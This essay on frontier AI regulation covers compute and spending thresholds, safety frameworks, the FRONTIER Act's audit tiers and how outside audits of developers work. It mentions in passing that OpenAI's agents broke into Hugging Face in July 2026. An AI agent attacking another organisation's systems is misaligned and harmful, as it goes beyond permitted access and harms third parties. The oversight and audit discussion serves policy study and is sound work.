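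These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare models by parameter count alone, while training compute depends on both parameters and training data. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, as much as training one with 80 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. A small model can therefore beat a large one without using less compute. Hooker also objected that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that objection still holds.

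Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has tested the link between compute and capability more directly. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from scores on standard tests. To check the method, its researchers set aside a model whose compute they knew, worked out the relationship between scores and compute from other models, and used that to predict its compute. Their predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, for models whose compute varied about fiftyfold. Compute and capability clearly rose together, but not closely enough to settle cases near a threshold. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores, which would put it above Europe's threshold.

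Epoch AI did not use this method for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, because the relationship may differ for them. OpenAI released the first well-known examples, o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, in September 2024. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini and its successors, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably fell below even Europe's threshold of 10^25.

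California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so even a developer that the law already covers could release a small reasoning model without one.

Reasoning models weakened the link because they changed how developers divide their compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when thresholds first appeared, roughly 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. By mid-2025, industry observers thought that later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning, took 10 to 20 percent. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that once had to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training can now get the same result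 by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training.

If a dollar buys the same compute in both cases, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations now needs about 1.1 × 10^25, which takes it from California's threshold almost down to Europe's. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies from test to test, but it is still large compared with ordinary progress in algorithms. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, as research cited earlier found, a tenfold gain should take about two and a half years.

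The same change explains why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, though it labels the figure low-precision. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was below California's threshold despite being one of the most capable models of its day. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to match the growth in compute across earlier GPT models.

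Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. OpenAI had used the new methods on a smaller model because it lacked the time and data to use them on a very large one, and a developer can't keep multiplying the compute for one stage of training once that stage takes up much of the budget. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* now ranks GPT-6 Astra first on its capabilities index, but a high score can't confirm the prediction because reasoning methods have made scores a less reliable guide to compute.

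### Compute at the time of use

A reasoning model also does better when it uses more compute on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute thresholds, finds that none of them imposes any duty based on this compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute per answer usually makes up for cutting training compute by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26. Each answer would cost far more, which would ruin a company serving millions of users but might be acceptable to someone who needed only a few good answers, such as an attacker searching for one software vulnerability.

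*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute, the compute used to run it. The paper also explains why officials can't just add inference compute to the training total. The amount depends on how each customer runs the model, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a score based on a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. Someone would still have to choose the weights and guess how people will use the model.

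The gap is likely to grow. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had increased 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

### How many models the thresholds cover

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26, at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection includes only notable models, so the full numbers could be higher.

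Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. Without an update, the threshold will cover more and more ordinary large models while still missing some small reasoning models.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically every year to cover a fixed percentile of new models. That would keep a regulator's workload more manageable, but developers would lose the advance notice that makes compute attractive as a trigger, because they could not be sure before training whether a model would be covered. The threshold would also cover the same share of models however many of them were dangerous.

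### What to include in the count

A developer near a compute threshold can fall above or below it depending on what it counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute a developer uses to produce a model, including compute for versions it discards. They would also count the training of a "teacher" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on another's output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended a narrower count that excludes repeated work and discarded versions.

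Casper and colleagues make two exceptions. A developer would not count open models and data that it got free from others, partly because it often can't find out how much compute went into them. It also would not count work done only to reduce risks to society, since counting that work would penalise developers for doing it.

Suppose an efficient laboratory trains a model and records all the compute behind it:

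| Activity | Operations | Running total under the broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the final model | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning and other later training | 1 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Repeating work after failed runs | 0.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Training versions it discarded | 1 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
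| Training a teacher model | 4 × 10^25 | 13.5 × 10^25 |
| Training and tests done only for safety | 0.2 × 10^25 | Not counted |
| Another company's free open model, used to filter data | 2 × 10^25 | Not counted |

If the laboratory counts only the final model's own training, it reports 7 × 10^25 operations, 30 percent below California's threshold. The broad count gives 1.35 × 10^26, 35 percent above the threshold.

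The teacher model makes the largest difference here. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model it used as a teacher. But if a teacher helped to train five models, the broad count would add its full compute to all five totals, even though the developer trained it only once.

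Pistillo and Villalobos would instead adjust for the benefit of distillation by assuming that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to ten. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher and 2 × 10^25 to train a student. Adding the two gives 6 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold, but multiplying the student's compute by ten gives 2 × 10^26, which is twice the threshold. The multiplier may be a better guide to what the student can do, but the sum is a safer basis for a legal duty because an official can check it against computing bills, whereas the multiplier comes from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings.

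Fine-tuning someone else's model is harder to cover with a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they found a measurable performance gain, about 2 percent, at roughly that point. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pretraining compute, so the 15 percent rule would miss most fine-tuning.

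Casper and colleagues reason that an open model already gives everyone its abilities, so a company that fine-tunes it should count only what it adds. They suggest an exception for developers that recently released the open model themselves, for example within the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it and restart its count at zero.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise cases where it isn't obvious whether a model should be covered. A model might keep learning after its release, so that every use adds to its training. A developer might also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then train a new model below the threshold. States could settle these cases differently, so the same model might be covered in Illinois and exempt in New York.

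Casper and colleagues would have developers file itemised reports that an auditor could check. A company close to the threshold would then need an audit just to find out whether the law applied to it. The problem is smaller for the largest developers, because a model such as Grok-3 is above 10^26 operations however officials count them.

### Triggers based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by basing the trigger on a company's spending. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced models on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim that the models perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. Legislators could change the amount, count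 only spending on compute, or combine the spending test with a compute test.

OpenAI's recent history supports using a spending trigger. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the training compute of its main model was probably falling. According to Epoch AI, most of the company's compute in 2024 went into experiments, which a count of final training runs leaves out. A spending trigger would have covered the company in both years, whatever the size of its models.

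Spending can also be hard to measure. Epoch AI's 2024 figure for OpenAI starts from reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for one year's share of the cost of research chips. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost of those chips over two years, so it counted them as $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the chips would have cost $4 billion and the total would be $7 billion. OpenAI is far above $1 billion either way, but the assumption could determine whether a smaller developer exceeds that amount. Still, accountants have long dealt with such questions, and companies already have to answer them for investors and tax authorities.

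Ball's (2025) draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require a developer to have a public safety framework if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over the previous 36 months. The total would include staff, data and contractors but exclude general overheads. A laboratory spending $400 million a year would reach $1.2 billion after three years and come under the draft, but the sample definition Ball wrote with Ramakrishnan would never cover it.

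The draft could also apply to a developer too late. A newly covered developer would have 120 days to publish its framework after its audited accounts first showed that it had crossed the threshold, and a well-funded company could train and release a powerful model before then. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers planned spending, which solves the timing problem but requires officials to know what a company plans to spend.

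### Splitting a company to stay below the line

A developer might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among several companies. Two subsidiaries that each spent $600 million would both be below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this trick:

| Legal test | Where courts or officials use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | Corporate law | Disregards the separation between a company and its owners when they abuse it |
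| Substantive consolidation | Bankruptcy | Pools the assets and debts of related companies |
| Integrated enterprise | Labour law | Treats closely linked companies as one employer |
| Common control | Banking regulation | Groups companies under the same control |

Ball's draft statute includes a control test that adds together the spending of affiliates. Control can mean owning 25 percent of the votes, having the right to appoint most of the board, or otherwise exercising a controlling influence. The two subsidiaries would therefore count as one developer with $1.2 billion in spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a bad-faith attempt to split a company would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

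Their answer is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for partnerships. Two independent companies could each spend $600 million on a joint model without either controlling the other. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer, and a spending law could use the same definition.

### Dangerous models from smaller companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about evasion than about the objection that dangerous abilities could spread widely. A model well behind the frontier might then help many people make biological weapons, and its developer might spend far less than $1 billion. They accept that regulating the largest companies might not be enough in that case, though they think it would still be necessary. If only a few smaller firms built such models, a separate set of company rules might work. If many did, governments might consider strict controls on using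 or possessing the models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They say they have no very good answer, but they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models trail the best closed ones by four months (*Our latest work*). In October, it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A company with a modest budget can therefore already start from an open model with abilities that only the leading developers had earlier in the same year.

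### Three developers under three tests

This section compares three invented developers: the efficient laboratory from the compute count, a large laboratory, and a start-up that fine-tunes another company's open-weight model. The combined test is the one California and Illinois use for large frontier developers.

| | Large laboratory | Efficient laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 or 1.35 × 10^26, depending on the count | 10^24 of its own, added to a model that took 2 × 10^26 |
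| AI research spending per year | $6 billion | $400 million | $5 million |
| Revenue last year | $10 billion | $60 million | $1 million |
| **Compute test:** above 10^26 | Covered | Covered only under the broad count | Covered only if the open model's training counts |
| **Spending test:** above $1 billion a year | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| **Combined test:** above 10^26, and revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed |

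All three tests cover the large laboratory, so the choice between them matters mainly for the other two developers.

Missing the efficient laboratory is the most serious error, and the public bears the consequences. The laboratory trains its own models and decides what to release, and reasoning methods could bring it close to the frontier. Under the combined test, it would need no safety framework or auditor. If the broad count applied, it would still have the lighter duties that California and Illinois place on every frontier developer, such as reporting critical incidents. Checks on the large laboratory would give some protection, because they might reveal a dangerous ability months before the efficient laboratory's model acquired it. They would not give this protection if the efficient laboratory's model acquired the ability first.

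Covering the start-up by mistake would mostly hurt the start-up and its customers. If a yearly audit cost $1 million, it would take a fifth of the start-up's research budget but only about 0.02 percent of the large laboratory's. The public would gain little, because anyone else who downloaded the open model could also remove its safeguards.

A spending condition would protect the start-up as well as the revenue condition does, and it would miss fewer dangerous companies. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend $3 billion a year on research and sell nothing while using a very powerful model internally. The combined test would exempt it from the framework and the audit because it had no revenue, but a spending test would cover it.

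Casper and colleagues recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would be enough to trigger regulation. A developer can lower its compute by paying people to write training data, or lower its costs by having a model generate the data, but doing both at once is harder. This approach suits light duties, such as notifying the government and reporting incidents, because they would place little burden on a company covered by mistake. A yearly audit needs a narrower trigger. Ball's threshold, based on total spending over three years, would cover the efficient laboratory once it had sustained its budget for long enough, but not the start-up.

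## Whether a company should be audited against its own standard

In Illinois, auditors judge a developer that meets the audit trigger mostly against its own safety framework. One objection is that a developer can make weak commitments, keep all of them and still be dangerous.

### How the more careful developer can get the worse report

Suppose two developers train similar models. The first promises to test its model every month for help with making pathogens, to have outside biologists repeat each test, and to stop training if the model exceeds a stated score. The second promises only "appropriate evaluations" before release. During the year, the first developer misses two of its twelve tests, and the second runs a single short test. The first developer's auditor may have to report a material deviation, while the second's has none to report because the company kept its promise. A reader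 comparing the two reports could conclude that the second developer was safer, although it did far less testing.

The law can strengthen a company's incentive to keep its own standard vague. Illinois can seek penalties when a large developer breaks its own framework, so every specific promise adds some legal risk. A company's lawyers would have good reason to replace "we will test monthly" with "we aim to test regularly". Ball and Ramakrishnan saw a similar danger in rules triggered by a model's capabilities, because such rules give developers a reason to look for fewer capabilities.

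A statute can limit the problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover. But a developer could address each subject in a few vague sentences, leaving the auditor very little to check.

### Why legislators still rely on companies' promises

The main defence of company-written frameworks is that nobody has a better standard ready. At a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That would help with matters such as computer security and record-keeping, where other industries have long experience, but less with deciding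 when a model is too dangerous to release.

Companies also know more than officials about their own models and methods, and the "trust but verify" approach relies on this knowledge. When several developers publish frameworks, outsiders can compare them, ask why one company ignores a danger that another tests for, and press it to improve. A legislature can then turn the best practices into requirements for all developers.

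This works only if the frameworks are specific enough to compare. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, how much detail a framework needs is one of the choices California is making now and will live with for years. A state that required precise commitments, such as named tests and numerical limits, would make it harder for companies to hide behind vague promises, but it would also be writing part of the standard itself.

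### What companies have done with their promises

Companies can lower their own standards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the earliest safety frameworks, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

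The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, and may do harm if those rivals are less careful. Transformer titled its article on the change more bluntly, "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic may have had a sensible reason to drop the promise, but the promise was most valuable when keeping it would have meant losing the company's position.

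An auditor checking Anthropic's compliance with its own policy in January 2026 would have asked whether the company was ready to honour its pledge to pause. By March, the policy no longer contained that pledge, so Anthropic could have received a better report for a weaker policy. A law like the Illinois act would have required Anthropic to publish its justification for the change within 30 days, but would not have prevented it from making the change.

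OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet the strengthened controls. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules and had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. No legislature could have changed a statute so quickly, which is an advantage of letting companies write their own rules. But OpenAI made these changes only after its agents had attacked another company. If it had followed its earlier rules in July, it would have passed a compliance audit despite the attack.

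These two cases suggest that company-written standards suit some precautions better than others. A developer can sensibly design its own tests, because it knows its models best and a better test does little to help its rivals. But a company's willingness to keep a promise to delay a profitable model depends on what its competitors do. If an outside standard binds every leading developer, none of them can use the others as an excuse to break that promise.

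### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the main attempt in the U.S. Congress to combine a company's own promises with an outside judgement. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The sponsors argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) that it would protect the public from catastrophic risk and give developers a single national standard.

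The bill divides developers into three tiers. It totals the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and recalculates on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Who is in it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but it must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents |
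| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A yearly compliance audit against its own framework |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The compliance audit, plus a continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

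*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. The revenue and spending thresholds cover three years, so a developer could reach the top tier by averaging about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and about $3.3 billion a year in AI spending.

The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would reach 1.05 × 10^26 and come under the bill.

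The wording is less clear for a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. The start-up in the previous section added 10^24 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26. The combined total is above the threshold, so the result would seem to be a frontier model. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained such a model "using" the required amount of compute, and the start-up used only about 0.5% of the total. If the start-up counts as a frontier developer, it would have to produce transparency and incident reports despite its tiny budget, but it would not need an audit.

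The efficient laboratory would probably not have to write a framework or hire an auditor, because its compute count would fall below the threshold. Its final model took 7 × 10^25 operations, and the bill does not list discarded versions or the training of a teacher model among the things to count. The laboratory earned $60 million last year and spends $400 million a year, or $1.2 billion over three years, so it would be a large frontier developer if its compute were above the threshold.

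Officials could not fix this by regulation, because the bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider better algorithms when reviewing the thresholds, although better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

*Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the lack of a revenue test in the lowest tier. An earlier draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The improvement is only partial. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year and had no revenue would now have to report incidents, but it would still not need a framework or an audit, because the large tier requires more than $50 million in revenue.

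### What each assessor would have to decide

The bill's compliance audit closely follows the Illinois model but gives auditors broader access, which expressly covers personnel and systems as well as records. An auditor could therefore insist on interviewing the staff who ran a safety test.

A company would have only partial control over its framework, because the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that frameworks must conform to these minimums, though the part of the bill that creates the duty to write a framework does not mention them. Demanding minimums would largely answer the objection about weak promises, but if they only repeated the bill's list of subjects, the vague developer from the earlier example could still pass.

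In the adequacy assessment, an IVO would also judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The assessment would have to cover the company's internal use of its models as well as public releases. An IVO might give little weight to the stricter developer's two missed tests if its other precautions were strong, and the vaguer developer would need more than its perfect record to pass.

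An IVO would report at least every six months and send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. In Illinois, the developer sees the report first. Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's test for help with pathogens is too easy:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer must tell the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommended corrections.
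2. Within another seven days, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary the key findings, the IVO's opinion and a copy of its framework.

If an IVO learned something new between reports, such as an unexpected ability in a model, and concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would then have seven days to submit a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check another assessor's results. These provisions matter because AI can change a lot in the six months between reports.

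An unfavourable opinion would not automatically force the developer to change its practices. The bill lets regulations specify when corrective action is mandatory, and reserves emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks. Until those regulations existed, a developer could answer every report on time, disagree with the IVO and carry on as before.

Under the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, every large developer would have had to hire a licensed IVO to check both compliance and adequacy, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act keeps the adequacy assessment only for the very large tier. That reduces the demand for scarce assessors, but if a developer had spent, say, $8 billion in three years, nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its framework was good enough.

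### How an assessor would get and keep a licence

The bill does not give IVOs a finished standard, so each applicant would propose its own benchmarks, measurements and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, and a way to keep all of this up to date. It would also have to describe its staff's technical qualifications and name any subcontractors. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding it independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan adequate.

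This resembles Dean Ball's framework, except that the largest developers would have to hire an IVO, and the IVO would be protected from lawsuits instead of the developer. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury that it caused through wilful misconduct.

The threat of losing its licence would therefore be the main pressure on an IVO to work carefully. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, departed materially from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

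That exception gives an IVO a reason to report problems, since staying silent is riskier for it than giving a warning. It could also lead IVOs to write long lists of minor recommendations, mostly to protect themselves, and officials would then have to work out which ones mattered.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, doubts that the government could do its part in time. The bill defines the new Under Secretary's post but authorises no budget or hiring powers for an office, and allows it to collect only limited fees. The commentary argues that creating a new office instead of relying more on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would make the 180-day deadline for regulations even harder to meet. This is a serious weakness because the system depends on officials evaluating every method an applicant proposes. Congress could fix it fairly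 easily if it were willing to fund the office.

Supporters of auditing still saw progress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" but asked for further improvements, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more guarded.

### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

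Everything an IVO concludes would depend on the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It prescribes no formula, but the simplest way to apply the definition is to compare expected values. If B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe after all precautions, and D is the damage it would cause, the mitigation is acceptable when:

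B > p × D

Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $20 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost equals the expected benefit when the probability of catastrophe is 2 percent. The developer's precautions are acceptable if the probability is lower than that, and the developer needs better ones if it is higher.

An adequacy assessment usually asks whether the remaining risk is acceptably low, but under the bill's standard, a more valuable model may carry more risk. If its expected benefit were $200 billion, the same model would pass even with a 19 percent chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Few people would call that risk acceptable, particularly among those who would suffer the damage but get little of the benefit. The definition does not specify whose benefits count, and the developer will usually know the most about the benefits and have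 a reason to exaggerate them.

The test may also excuse a company from taking cheap precautions. If the model above, with its expected benefit of $20 billion, has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected damage is $10 billion. A $50 million precaution that halved that chance would prevent $5 billion in expected damage. Skipping it would look careless in an ordinary negligence case, but the model already passes the bill's test without it, and under the bill, IVOs are to recommend the corrections "necessary to achieve" acceptable levels. An IVO might recommend the precaution anyway, but the developer could reply that the law did not require it.

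Congress could address both problems by capping risk regardless of the benefits and by requiring any precaution that prevents much more harm than it costs. The Under Secretary might try to do the same through the minimum requirements for assessments, but a developer could then argue in court that the regulations went beyond the statute's definition.

### Who can judge adequacy when experts disagree

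The formula is easy to use once someone has chosen p, but nobody can reliably measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose one expert puts the chance for the $20 billion model at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. The expected damage is then $1 billion or $50 billion, so the model passes or fails depending on whose estimate is used, even though both experts have seen the same tests.

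The bill allows several licensed IVOs, each with its own methods, so two of them could disagree in this way. A developer would have an obvious reason to choose the more optimistic one. The Under Secretary, advised by expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, could refuse to license an applicant whose methods seemed too lenient. But the bill mentions the panels only in connection with issuing and revoking licences, not in connection with settling disputes about a particular developer.

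Experience would not settle many of these disputes either. An expert who gives a model a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe still thinks it probably won't, so the absence of harm would not prove that expert wrong. A catastrophe would not prove that an estimate of 0.1 percent had been unreasonable. So if the Under Secretary wanted to revoke a licence because a verified model had inadequate precautions, the decision would often depend on the office's own estimate of the risk.

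So a public official would set the standard, even though private bodies wrote the methods and carried out the assessments. That is probably right, since the public bears the risk and someone accountable to it should decide how much is tolerable. But it brings back the problem of political discretion, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary. ARI's own blueprint is more direct and reserves that judgement for government examiners.

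An assessor can still find many serious faults without estimating a probability. A framework is inadequate on anyone's view of the risk if the developer's test is so easy that every model passes, or if it sets a danger threshold but names nobody with the power to stop a release. The first years of assessments would probably be most useful for finding faults like these. For questions that do depend on the probability, the Under Secretary could require each IVO to state the probability and benefits it had assumed, so that officials could see which assumption produced a favourable result.

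### Support, revisions and rival bills

On September 15, 2026, CBS News reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had told lawmakers the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the requirement for independent audits. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate of this kind. A company can more easily support an audit when it will write most of the standard itself, so OpenAI's position on the adequacy assessment would be more revealing.

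Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review both the companies and their models. The framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. It would therefore include heavily funded laboratories with no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act exempts from having a framework.

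The sharpest dispute over the FRONTIER Act has been about state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which could leave a weak federal standard as the only one. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

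On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the federal bill that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could require adequacy assessments for developers below the bill's top tier. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revision would expand incident reporting. Developers would also have to disclose recursive self-improvement (using AI to build new AI with few people involved) and let auditors examine it.

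Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had released only the summary, so nobody could yet check whether the new text kept the definition of acceptable mitigation. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join his party's House leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill would also let states go further.

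LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like other unfinished bills, it will lapse in January unless the House and Senate pass it first. At the December panel, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one either. Fiefia said that Utah's lawmakers were considering whether to mandate audits themselves.

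## How an audit of an AI developer works and what it can find

A developer controls nearly all the evidence for an audit, whether the auditor judges it by the developer's own framework or by a federal minimum. In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed a method for getting that evidence and a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to show how far readers can trust the result. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information, so a scorecard based only on published documents doesn't count.

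### From scope to report

The developer and the auditor first agree on the audit's scope. The researchers propose covering at least four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer didn't intend, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The California and New York laws leave out social harms.

Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, they want to look at the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one system can be misleading about the company. An auditor might find that a public chatbot has good safeguards, but employees might be using a more capable research model with hardly any. The developer might also give the chatbot new tools a week after the audit, and the public would then be using a system the auditor hasn't examined.

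To avoid these mistakes, the auditor looks at the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware records can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, because the run would leave a large amount of computing time unexplained.

Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. "Gray-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access includes all of them, including the weights. To protect the developer's secrets, the auditor may have to work on the company's premises, as Illinois allows, or on a monitored laptop. The auditor also needs to keep its tests private, because a developer that could watch them could train its next model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the researchers think the auditor should count the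 refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The auditor then collects evidence by reading test results, incident reports and records of decisions, interviewing staff, and repeating some of the company's tests. Ideally, the auditor writes down the questions and the criteria for success before seeing any results, which makes it harder to relax them after a bad result. The auditor should record the methods in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work.

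Before the auditor finalises the findings, the company can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. For example, if the auditor found no record of a required test, the company might produce one from another server. The auditor records the company's objections, and an arbitrator can settle disputes that would otherwise delay the audit.

The audit report states the scope, anything the auditor left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasons for them. The board and sometimes regulators receive the full text, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

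Some of the audit has to be repeated almost immediately. The researchers suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance and security once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would prompt its own review, and software would continuously monitor settings that can change from day to day. A favourable conclusion would lapse if the facts behind it changed.

### The four assurance levels

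Higher levels require more access, time and money. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

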